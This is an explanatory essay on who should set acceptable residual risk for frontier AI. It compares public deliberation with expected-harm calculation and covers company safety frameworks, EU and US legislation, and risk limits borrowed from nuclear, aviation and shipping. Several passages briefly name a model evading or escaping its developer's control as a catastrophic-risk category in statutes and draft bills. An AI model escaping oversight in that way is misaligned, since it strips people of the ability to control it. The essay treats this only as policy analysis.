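# Who should set the acceptable residual risk for AI developers: public deliberation or expected-harm calculation

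## What residual risk is and who sets the limit today

Residual risk is the risk that remains after AI developers have put safeguards in place. Developers test their systems for dangerous abilities, then train the models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and protect the model files from theft. None of these safeguards works every time, and much of the remaining risk falls on people who had no part in building the system.

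There are two broad ways to set the limit on residual risk. One is deliberation, in which citizens or representatives of interested groups hear evidence, exchange reasons and reach a judgement. The other is to estimate expected harm and weigh it against the benefits and the cost of further safeguards. Analysts calculate expected harm by multiplying the probability of each harmful outcome they consider by its severity and adding up the results. At present, developers of the most capable AI models mostly set the limit themselves, under varying amounts of legal supervision, and neither method decides it.

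### The terms

In safety work, risk has two parts: the probability of harm to people and the severity of that harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards. For example, describing the risk that somebody uses a chatbot's help to release a pathogen requires both the probability, such as one in 10,000 each year, and the severity, such as 1,000 deaths (the numbers are invented).

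Now the developer adds a filter that stops 99 of every 100 such attempts. If the filter works equally well against everyone, the residual risk is one chance in a million per year of the same 1,000 deaths. It probably stops a smaller share of attempts by determined experts, which is one reason residual risk is hard to estimate.

A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk in the same two terms, for instance "no more than one chance in a million per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 or more". A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards. OpenAI has an unusually exact one for AI that speeds up AI research. It is met when a leap between model generations like the one from o1 to o3 takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace is kept up for several months (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating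 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

Developers like capability thresholds because they can test what a model is able to do, whereas nobody can run the catastrophe a thousand times and count. But ability is only one ingredient of risk. For small probabilities, the yearly chance of a misuse disaster is roughly

N × f × h

where N is the number of people who try, f the fraction of attempts that get past the safeguards, and h the chance that the model's help then turns an attempt into a disaster. With 100 attempts, a failure rate of 1 in 100 and h at 1 in 10,000, the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000. If 1,000 people try instead, the risk is ten times higher, and no test of the model will show it. Stelling and her co-authors, who rated the safety policies of twelve AI companies, looked for commitments to watch outside factors of this kind, such as the skills of attackers. Ten of the twelve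 scored 10% or less.

Marginal risk is the increase in risk over a chosen baseline. If the yearly chance of an engineered outbreak is 1 in 1,000 without a new model and 1.2 in 1,000 with it, the marginal risk of releasing the model is 0.2 in 1,000. The result depends on what the baseline includes. If it includes the models that competitors have already released, five developers in a row can each add 0.2 in 1,000 and describe their own contribution as small, while together doubling the yearly chance to 2 in 1,000.

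### Three decisions under one name

"Setting the acceptable risk" runs together three decisions, which need not have the same decider.

An attacker might use a model that is good at finding software flaws to shut down a hospital, empty bank accounts or read a politician's mail. Somebody has to decide which of these harms count and how heavily, including how much stolen money is as bad as a death. Somebody has to set the limit on how likely a hospital shutdown may be before the developer must hold the model back. And somebody has to judge whether this model, with its safeguards, falls under that limit.

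Established risk management separates setting the limit from estimating the risk, at least on paper. In the process Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation first sets its scope and its criteria for acceptable risk in a planning stage, then estimates the risk, and then compares the estimate with the criteria. Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". This definition is sensible, but it doesn't specify who is entitled to report what those values are.

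Different bodies could make the three decisions. A legislature could list the harms, a citizen panel could propose the limit, and engineers and outside auditors could test the model. One company could also make all three decisions in a single document. The public's role needs a separate argument for each decision. Even if the public should have a say in which harms count, it doesn't follow that it should interpret test results, and the ability to run a test doesn't give an expert special standing to decide how many deaths are too many.

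Of the three judgements, the one about a particular model seems the most technical, but it also depends partly on values. Suppose the limit is one in a million per year and the evaluators' estimate runs from one in 100,000 to one in 100 million. The model meets the limit at the middle of that range but exceeds it at the pessimistic end. Which estimate should count depends on who ought to bear the consequences of our uncertainty, and we can't settle that by testing the model further.

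### What the companies decide for themselves

The present arrangement dates from May 2024, when sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. ("Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day.) Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would count as intolerable. It also promised to explain how it chose the thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Companies were to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". The commitments set no numerical limit and give no outside body the power to approve one. They were voluntary and remain so in December 2026. More companies signed later. Stelling and colleagues count twelve that have published frameworks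 and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that promised one but have not published it.

The published frameworks mostly use if-then rules, which require safeguards of a certain standard once a model reaches a certain level of ability. In principle, a company could derive such a rule by deciding how much risk it will tolerate, modelling how the ability could lead to harm, and working out how good the safeguards must be to keep the remaining risk under that limit. Stelling and her co-authors found no framework that shows this reasoning in advance. Companies often define thresholds with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. No company commits to a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) may succeed. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to a "heightened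 risk of severe harm" but does not define "heightened" or "severe". It declines to give acceptance criteria for the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, saying that its thresholds for that risk are still exploratory.

Some companies do give figures. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sets its misuse threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The two thresholds differ by at least a factor of ten, as one would expect when each company sets its own. Both specify only severity. OpenAI does not disclose what probability of severe harm it would accept, and none of the twelve frameworks expresses a risk tolerance as severity combined with probability.

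The December 2025 rating includes a criterion for whether a company seeks external guidance or public input when it sets its risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues report that every company scored 0% except Google DeepMind, which scored 10% for drawing on "relevant high-quality research" and information shared through industry forums, rather than for consulting the public. They also found that no company documents any process for setting its tolerance, although the Seoul signatories had promised to explain how they chose their thresholds.

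The raters, then at the nonprofit SaferAI, took their 65 criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation and call the result an aspirational benchmark. The best overall score was 34% and the median 18%, so a low score on one criterion is not unusual. The raters also read only the frameworks, so a company that consulted people without writing it into its framework would still get a zero. The rating does show that hardly any company has committed in its framework to consulting outsiders.

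A company that sets its own risk limit can also change it, and several frameworks allow for this when competitors go first. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in the rating, from May 2025, said that Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Meta's framework has a comparable effect, since it applies where a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. There is a reasonable case for such clauses, because a careful developer that holds back when the danger already exists gives up revenue and influence but prevents little harm. However, this argument depends on the existing level of risk used as the baseline, and each developer that relies on it raises that baseline for the next. Stelling and colleagues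 warn of a collective weakening of standards for this reason.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and replaced the policy with version 3.0, which relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. The new version dropped a commitment to pause the training of more capable models if safeguards proved inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company could loosen its own limit without anyone else's consent. The rating does not reflect this change.

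### The European Union: "judged to be acceptable"

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a general law on residual risk from AI. Article 9 covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI components of products such as medical devices. Article 9(5) requires providers to manage risk so that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who makes that judgment. In practice the provider makes it first, because the provider has to run the risk management system, and authorities can check the work afterwards. The Act gives neither of them a numerical limit or a method for setting one.

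The lawmakers disagreed about how far providers must reduce risk. The European Commission's 2021 draft required them to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Read literally, this would make a provider triple its costs if doing so could cut wrongful rejections of job applicants from 1.0% to 0.9%, and then seek further reductions. The European Parliament's 2023 amendments instead required that residual risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and that providers reduce risks as far as technically feasible. The legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino sided with the Parliament in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023). They thought the Commission's wording was unworkable, and argued that a standard of reasonableness, familiar from negligence law, lets decision-makers weigh the cost of a further precaution against the harm it prevents.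 They added that such judgements need civic legitimacy, with guidance from regulators and input from the people affected.

The final text is a compromise. Providers must reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The sentence on acceptability no longer includes the word "reasonably", but Article 9(3) still limits the risks covered to those that design, development or technical information can reasonably mitigate or eliminate. So it remains open to argument how far cost can excuse a provider from reducing a risk. British safety law has an older formula for this, "as low as reasonably practicable". Feasibility and acceptability are also separate requirements. A provider may do everything feasible and still be left with a risk that is too high, and the article gives no guidance on where that threshold lies.

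Article 9 does not bind anyone yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

General-purpose models, the kind behind the large chatbots, have been subject to separate rules since August 2025. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and mitigate it. According to Stelling and colleagues, providers usually comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which outside experts drafted with wide consultation, and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the underlying duties are legally binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

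The Code sets more specific requirements for residual risk than the Seoul commitments do. For each systemic risk, signatories must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, though they may add estimates of risk. They must justify the tiers, explain how they will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for error. They must not proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable by this standard. But each signatory writes its own tiers, and although the AI Office has considerable power to object that a framework is badly reasoned, there is no public limit that every provider has to meet.

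### The United States: fifty deaths or a billion dollars

American lawmakers have been more willing to specify numbers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature set the casualty figure at 100 in the RAISE Act it first passed in 2025. Later amendments brought that law close to California's text, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3261, used a figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries, and Anthropic was backing it in April, according to Fortune (2026).

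The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, uses California's figures almost word for word. The incident must involve a model that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The definition also includes a marginal-risk test, under which help with a weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", and information already available elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

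None of these figures limits residual risk. A limit would have to set a maximum yearly probability for incidents with at least 50 deaths, and the statutes give only the number of deaths. Suppose one model has a 1-in-10 yearly chance of causing an incident with 60 deaths and another has a chance of 1 in 10 million. The severity figure is the same for both, although the first risk is intolerable and the second is probably fine. The statutes address likelihood only through the words "foreseeable" and "material". These may well exclude the second model, but nobody has attached a number to them, so the line between the two could fall almost anywhere. The severity figure also excludes smaller incidents, however many there are. A model that contributed to ten separate incidents with 40 deaths each would have helped to kill 400 people without causing a single "catastrophic" event.

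The drafters were mostly not trying to set a limit. California's definition determines which harms a developer has to plan for and report on, and a severity figure alone is enough for that purpose. It is a mistake to read "50 deaths" as the amount of risk the law permits. California enforces limits that the companies write themselves. Under SB 53, large developers publish the thresholds they use, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note.

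A probability can't be compared with a risk threshold unless the severity of the harm is also specified. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, as AP noted in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). But "badly" might mean mass unemployment or human extinction.

The FRONTIER Act defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. This is in effect an expected-harm test. It weighs risk against benefit without setting a fixed limit on risk, so a model with twice the anticipated benefit may carry up to twice the risk. The parts of the bill that define and apply the test give no method for adding up the benefits or comparing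 them with deaths, and they do not address cases where some people receive the benefits and others bear the risk.

No single body would apply the limit throughout. Developers would identify the risk thresholds in their own frameworks. For the very largest developers, private verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether mitigation is acceptable, using benchmarks they propose themselves. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an "emergency order" to suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring explain in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Much of the decision about where the limit lies would therefore be made in approving a verification organisation's assessment plan.

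### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Reuters, in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relayed a Politico report that the developer Anthropic had been showing a draft bill to people in Congress. The draft would reportedly let the government stop the release or use of a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster that killed or badly hurt more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage, the thresholds in California's law. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

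The draft bill's condition concerns the risk of 50 deaths, so 50 people would not have to die before a model could be halted, although the headline of Truthout's critical account, *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, could suggest otherwise. But like the statutes, the draft as reported does not state how probable the harm must be. "Imminent" refers to timing and suggests a high probability without specifying one. This omission matters more than it does in SB 53, because the condition would decide whether a model stays on the market and not merely what its developer must report. A model with a steady 1-in-100 chance per year of a disaster that kills thousands might never count as an imminent risk, although its expected harm is far greater than that of a model certain to cause 51 injuries next week.

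The reported procedure divides the judgement about a particular model among independent evaluators, the Commerce Department and a federal judge. The evaluators, registered with Commerce, would periodically review the developer and its models and would have 72 hours to report any "imminent enumerated risk". Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other agency could suspend it. That restriction follows an episode in June when, Reuters notes, the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, which Truthout considers a conflict of interest.

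An Anthropic spokesperson described the draft as a version of the policy framework that the company had published in June, though the framework's emphasis is a little different. Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers report, at least every six months, on the risk in each category "that remains after accounting for the safety mitigations", which is residual risk. An agency could step in where the developer's assessment or an outside evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite active safeguards. "Significant" is vague too, but it is an easier bar to meet than "imminent". The framework also lists possible checks on the agency, including a rule that it may not act on its own assessment of the risk. This rule would guard against officials with a grudge or a political agenda, a plausible worry after the June suspension. But under it, the public body answerable to voters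 would never be able to decide for itself that a risk was too high.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), cautioned in November that the bill was an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. The draft would override some state laws on the same subjects. According to Trahan's office, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would do the same, moving the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level.

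None of this is federal law as of December 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) was introduced on 23 July and is pending in committee, according to LegiScan, and had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes first. Senators also discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Two weeks later those talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). The heads of the big AI companies did sign an accord with President Trump in September, which AP describes as voluntary. Democrats take over both houses in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to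 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill they pass still has to get past a president who favours "self-policing" by the industry.

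## How an expected-harm calculation produces a limit

The FRONTIER Act sets a test of benefits against risks but gives no method for calculating the result. Safety engineers and economists have worked on that problem for decades. They list the ways a system could cause harm, estimate the total expected harm, and compare how much of it a further safeguard would remove with what the safeguard would cost.

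### From scenarios to a total

The list of scenarios needs boundaries, and where they are set affects the result. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed how other industries set them. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight hour, and nuclear regulators per reactor per year. A one-year window would fit AI companies' planning, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so the window could miss an attack that a model had helped to start. American nuclear rules consider individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles, but for AI the area may have to be the whole world. The calculation also needs a rule for which consequences to attribute to the model. One possible rule includes harm to users and harm by malicious users but excludes job losses caused by AI.

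Analysts have no accident record for disasters that have never happened, so they break them into steps and estimate the probability of each. Nuclear and aviation engineers draw event trees, which run forward from a first failure to its consequences, and fault trees, which run backward from an accident to its possible causes. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, want AI developers to do the same. For a biological attack, the steps might be having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing more of it, preparing it and releasing it. If, for illustration, each step has a 1-in-4 chance of success once the one before it has succeeded, the whole attack has a 1-in-1,024 chance. Koessler and her co-authors suggest giving each step to a different assessor, which makes it harder for a company to steer the overall estimate towards the answer it wants.

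Where measurements are unavailable, experts have to make disciplined guesses. Campos and colleagues give the example of a survey in which experts name the task a model would have to perform before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by ten percentage points. Such estimates for AI are still much less reliable than the failure rates of aircraft parts. The analyst also has to state any increase in risk in absolute terms because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

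The next step is to convert deaths, injuries and financial losses into one unit, usually money. For deaths, analysts use the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard, and each would pay $100 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is a price for small reductions in risk spread over many people. It doesn't imply that anyone would accept $10 million in exchange for certain death, or that rescuers should abandon a trapped miner once they have spent that much.

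Spouge, Skjong and Olufsen (2015), in *Risk Acceptance and Cost Benefit Criteria Applied in the Maritime Industry*, call the same quantity the "value of preventing a fatality" and describe three ways to set it. The most old-fashioned is to count the economic output lost when a person dies, but this gives a pensioner's life very little value. Another is to find out what people would pay to lower the risk, as in the example. The third uses national income and life expectancy to find the point at which more spending on safety would lower the overall quality of life. In 2012 dollars, American road planners used $9.1 million, and the British used $2.8 million for road, rail and nuclear safety. Shipping regulators had a figure of $3 million, based on statistics from 1998. Spouge, Skjong and Olufsen recalculated it by the third method and got about $7 million.

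With everything in one unit, the expected harm is

E = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

where p is the probability of each scenario, s is its severity and n is the number of scenarios on the list. If a safeguard lowers the total from E to E′, its gain is E − E′. On a plain cost-benefit test, the developer should adopt the safeguard if it costs less than that.

Some harms are hard to express in money. For those, Campos and colleagues would let a developer describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability. For example, the limit could be a 10% chance per year that a model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then doesn't have to put a price on a blackout, but also can't compare the blackout with anything else.

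### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer is about to release a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, and a 1-in-10 chance of contributing to a $1 billion financial loss. At $10 million a life, the attack would do $100 billion of harm, so its expected harm is $100 million. The expected financial loss is also $100 million, which brings the expected harm of the release to $200 million.

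The developer could spend $150 million on a safeguard that halves both probabilities. The safeguard fails the plain test because it costs more than the $100 million gain.

The British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) requires a developer to keep reducing risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. Suppose a safeguard costs $150 million and the gain is worth $100 million. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the gain, the developer must spend up to $300 million, so the rule requires the safeguard. The rule deliberately favours safety over the budget of whoever creates the risk.

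Suppose the chance of the attack is 1 in 100. The expected harm rises to $1.1 billion and the safeguard's gain to $550 million, so the safeguard easily passes both tests. The result of the plain test changes at a probability of 1 in 500. Two people who disagree about the probability can therefore check whether their disagreement affects the decision. If one estimates 1 in 2,000 and the other 1 in 800, both should reject the safeguard on the plain test. The ALARP result is less sensitive to the probability. Even if the attack were impossible, halving the financial risk would be worth $50 million, and the safeguard's $150 million cost is exactly three times that.

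Shipping regulators would express this as a cost per death averted. The safeguard prevents five expected deaths for $150 million, a gross cost of $30 million each. Subtracting the $50 million in financial losses that it also prevents gives a net cost of $20 million each. Both figures are above $10 million, so the safeguard fails, as before. Spouge and colleagues find the distinction between gross and net cost logical but confusing, partly because the net cost is negative when a measure prevents financial losses greater than its own cost.

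So far the calculation has covered only one safeguard. It becomes a limit on residual risk when a developer goes through all the available safeguards and stops at the right one. Suppose the developer has four cheaper safeguards instead of the single expensive one, and each halves the remaining risk.

| Safeguard, in order | Cost | Harm removed | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | $10 million | $100 million | $100 million |
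| Filtering its outputs | $30 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Checking users' identities | $40 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Human review of suspicious requests | $60 million | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |

On the plain test, the developer stops after the filter because the identity checks cost more than they save. That leaves a 1-in-4,000 chance of the deadly attack. Under ALARP with a factor of three, the developer must add the identity checks but can skip the human review, which leaves a 1-in-8,000 chance. Both figures follow from the value of a life, the prices of the safeguards and the rule for stopping, and nobody chose them in advance. If human review became much cheaper, the acceptable residual risk would fall even if nobody's values changed.

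The developer still has to decide whether to release the model. On the plain test, it should if the benefits exceed the $50 million of remaining harm plus the $40 million spent on safeguards. That test could allow an enormous risk if the model were useful enough, and most regulators add upper and lower risk thresholds. For British nuclear plants, according to Koessler and her co-authors, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. ALARP governs the range between, and the cost of safeguards cannot excuse a risk above the upper threshold. Spouge and colleagues think the stopping rule usually matters more in practice than the upper threshold, since most ships would comply with the threshold anyway. They would still keep the threshold, partly because the public may distrust cost-benefit calculations. Critics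 of ALARP find it vague and blame it for excessive caution and for stifling innovation.

An AI developer can't observe a risk of 1 in 8,000, so it has to translate the limit into something testable. The rough formula for yearly misuse risk, N × f × h, can be turned round for this purpose. With N attempts a year, each with a chance h of ending in disaster once it gets past the safeguards, a limit L on the risk fixes the worst safeguard failure rate f that the developer can allow:

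f = L / (N × h)

If the limit is 1 in a million, there are 100 attempts a year and h is 1 in 10,000, the safeguards can let through no more than 1 attempt in 10,000. If a more capable model raises h to 1 in 1,000, the safeguards must be ten times better. Campos and colleagues likewise say that any two of tolerable risk, the model's ability and the strength of its safeguards determine the third. They add that developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice the variable developers control is the model's capability. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and only as one consideration among several until risk estimates improve.

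### Where regulators got their numbers

One source for these ceilings is the risks that people already live with. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr argued in *Social benefit versus technological risk* that society had reached acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and the deaths it causes through trial, error and correction. If he was right, accident statistics show how much risk people accept. By his count, conventional power stations caused about four deaths a year for every million kilowatts, and he used that rate as a benchmark for nuclear power. He also concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from things they choose to do, such as skiing, than from things imposed on them. This difference suggests that a limit for AI should be closer to the risk we accept from power stations than from skiing, because most of the people a model could harm never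 agreed to its release.

British regulators later compared nuclear risks with those of driving, and American regulators compared nuclear power with coal. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* includes a similar principle, that industry should not significantly increase the natural risks of daily life for people who haven't consented. A weakness of this approach is that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. Starr himself warned that authorities and dogma can distort the public's acceptance of a risk.

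As far as Koessler and her co-authors could tell, most regulators copied their limits from other industries. Many ended up with the same limit, a one-in-a-million risk of death per year for any individual. That may be reasonable for a chemical plant with 5,000 neighbours, where it permits one death every 200 years. But if an AI system exposed all eight billion people to that risk, the same limit would permit 8,000 deaths a year.

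Rocket launches are a well-documented case of agencies copying each other's risk limits. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, first took its limits from the Air Force, which allowed 30 expected casualties per million launches for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast waves). In 2010, after more than 5,000 launches, the Air Force decided that it could safely allow 100 per million for the three hazards together. NASA adopted the same figure that year. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) set the same limit, expressed as 1 expected casualty per 10,000 launches.

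This limit is strictly on expected harm, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of hurting one person counts the same as a 1-in-a-million chance of hurting a hundred. The FAA also rounds to one significant figure, so a risk of 149 expected casualties per million launches passes. Rounding spares companies and the agency some paperwork, but it raises the real limit to almost 50% above the stated one.

The launch record, though free of casualties, gives this number little support, because even if all 5,000 launches had been right at the new limit, the expected total would have been only half a casualty. The FAA made a similar point when a launch company cited the industry's successful history to request a "more realistic" limit on the risk to any one individual. The agency replied that one would expect to see no casualties in a few thousand launches with a limit of one in a million, and it left that limit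 unchanged.

Under aviation's best-known limit, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues calculate that this is once in 114,155 years of continuous flight by one plane. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would reach a billion hours in about 33 years. The definition of the failure already fixes the severity, so the limit only has to set a probability, whereas the American AI statutes set a death toll without a probability.

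The remaining way to justify a numerical limit is to derive it from costs and benefits. Few regulators have tried this systematically, and Koessler and her co-authors name shipping as the notable exception. Shipping regulators used airline revenue to measure how much society benefits from aviation per death, then applied that ratio to ships. To illustrate with invented figures, if airlines earn $1 billion for every death they cause, a ship that earns $20 million a year may cause 0.02 expected deaths a year. Under the resulting criteria, a tanker may have an accident that kills ten or more people at most once in 500 years, a dry cargo ship once in 1,000 years, and a passenger ferry that carries vehicles once in 100 years.

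Shipping borrowed the ratio from aviation because aviation had good statistics and an excellent safety record. This method therefore also involves copying, and it depends indirectly on what air passengers have accepted. Spouge and colleagues consider the maritime criteria more advanced than those of other industries but would still treat them as guidelines. They think most risk criteria across the field grew out of "expert judgement and political compromise".

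Applied to AI, the invented ratio would allow a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue to cause an expected 50 deaths a year. Koessler and her co-authors object that revenue leaves out many of AI's possible benefits, such as scientific discoveries, so the limit would be too strict. The limit could also be too lax, because a company can earn a lot from a product that does little good. They still think cost-benefit analysis may be necessary for AI, because there may be no other industry with comparable benefits whose limit could be copied.

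### Why calculate at all

The strongest practical reason for calculating expected harm is that people who don't calculate spend money on safety very unevenly. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published economic analyses of 587 measures that reduce the chance of early death in the United States. It adjusted the estimates to make them comparable and divided each measure's net cost by the years of life it saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000.

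Medical measures cost a median of $19,000 per year of life saved, measures against injury $48,000 and controls on toxic substances $2.8 million. At these medians, the money needed to save one year of life by controlling toxic substances would save nearly 150 through medical measures. A later summary of related work, published by the think tank NCPA, gives the example of radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus. Controlling them cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life per decade.

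Few people would openly choose a ratio of 150 to 1, although these figures don't prove that anyone wasted money. The collection includes measures that were analysed but never adopted, and there may be good reasons to pay more to protect people from factory toxins than from their own diet. AI developers could easily produce a similar disparity. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for biology, hacking and autonomous action without estimating the risk at each may tolerate a hundred times more expected harm in one area than in another without noticing. Koessler and colleagues see this as a reason to estimate risks in common units, although they concede that the estimates alone would bring this benefit, without a fixed limit.

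A fixed limit adds commitment. A company that has spent a great deal on training a model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable, which is harder if it has already published a figure. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit tolerance makes any later weakening visible. Exceptions to a numerical limit are still possible, but somebody has to ask for them. When SpaceX wanted to fly its Starship rocket on a near-orbital trajectory, it had to petition for a waiver of the 1-in-10,000 limit, and the FAA published a notice about it, *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory*.

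A company that has committed to a limit can't argue about it later, but it may be tempted to understate its risk estimate instead. With risks this uncertain, nobody may be able to prove that it did. Koessler and her co-authors suggest outside assessors and checks by regulators, who may have to make their own estimates. Such checks are feasible because the assumptions in a calculation are written down. In the invented release, a critic can dispute the 1 in 1,000, the 10,000 deaths or the claim that the safeguard halves the risk, and can work out how much each one changes the result. A critic can't do this when a company only announces that its safeguards are "adequate".

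The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) defends cost-benefit analysis partly because people tend to react to how bad a frightening outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. A plague designed with a chatbot's help sounds about as alarming at 1 in 10 million as at 1 in 1,000, but an expected-harm calculation justifies spending 10,000 times more to prevent the likelier one. Cost-benefit analysis requires the analyst to estimate that probability. Sunstein gives the example of genetically modified food, where many Europeans favor strict rules because the consequences are uncertain and real harm is possible, while many Americans reply that the likely benefits far outweigh the likely harms. The possibility of harm can't settle such a dispute by itself, because almost any choice, including a ban, could cause some harm.

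The calculation also corrects for people's tendency to treat small probabilities as zero, especially when the danger is unfamiliar. A developer who dismisses a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths as far-fetched is ignoring ten expected deaths. But the calculation assumes that it is legitimate to add up harms to different people and weigh them against other people's gains, which many moral philosophers dispute.

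### Why a company's own sum comes out too low

A company could accept all of this and still reach the wrong limit if it does the calculation for itself. In *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) examined this problem in the Norwegian oil industry. Norway's regulations require operators to write their own criteria for acceptable risk from major accidents and environmental harm, on the grounds that operators are fully responsible for finding and controlling hazards. They analysed this arrangement with expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker picks the option with the best probability-weighted outcome by its own standards. They concluded that criteria written by the industry would not in general serve society as a whole, and that the authorities should write them, as in the UK.

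Society as a whole bears both the cost of the safeguards and all of the remaining harm, so it does best by adding safeguards as long as an extra dollar spent on them removes more than a dollar of expected harm. The company also pays for the safeguards but bears only part of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. If it bears a fifth of the harm, it gains from spending an extra dollar only when that dollar removes more than five dollars of expected harm.

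In the invented example with four safeguards, such a company would train its model to refuse, since this costs $10 million and spares the company $20 million. It would not install the filter, which costs $30 million and would spare it only $10 million. The company would stop with $100 million of expected harm remaining, twice what the plain test allows when all the harm counts. The chance of the deadly attack would be 1 in 2,000, while society would accept 1 in 4,000. This could happen even if everyone at the company were honest and careful, and used perfect estimates and the correct value of a life.

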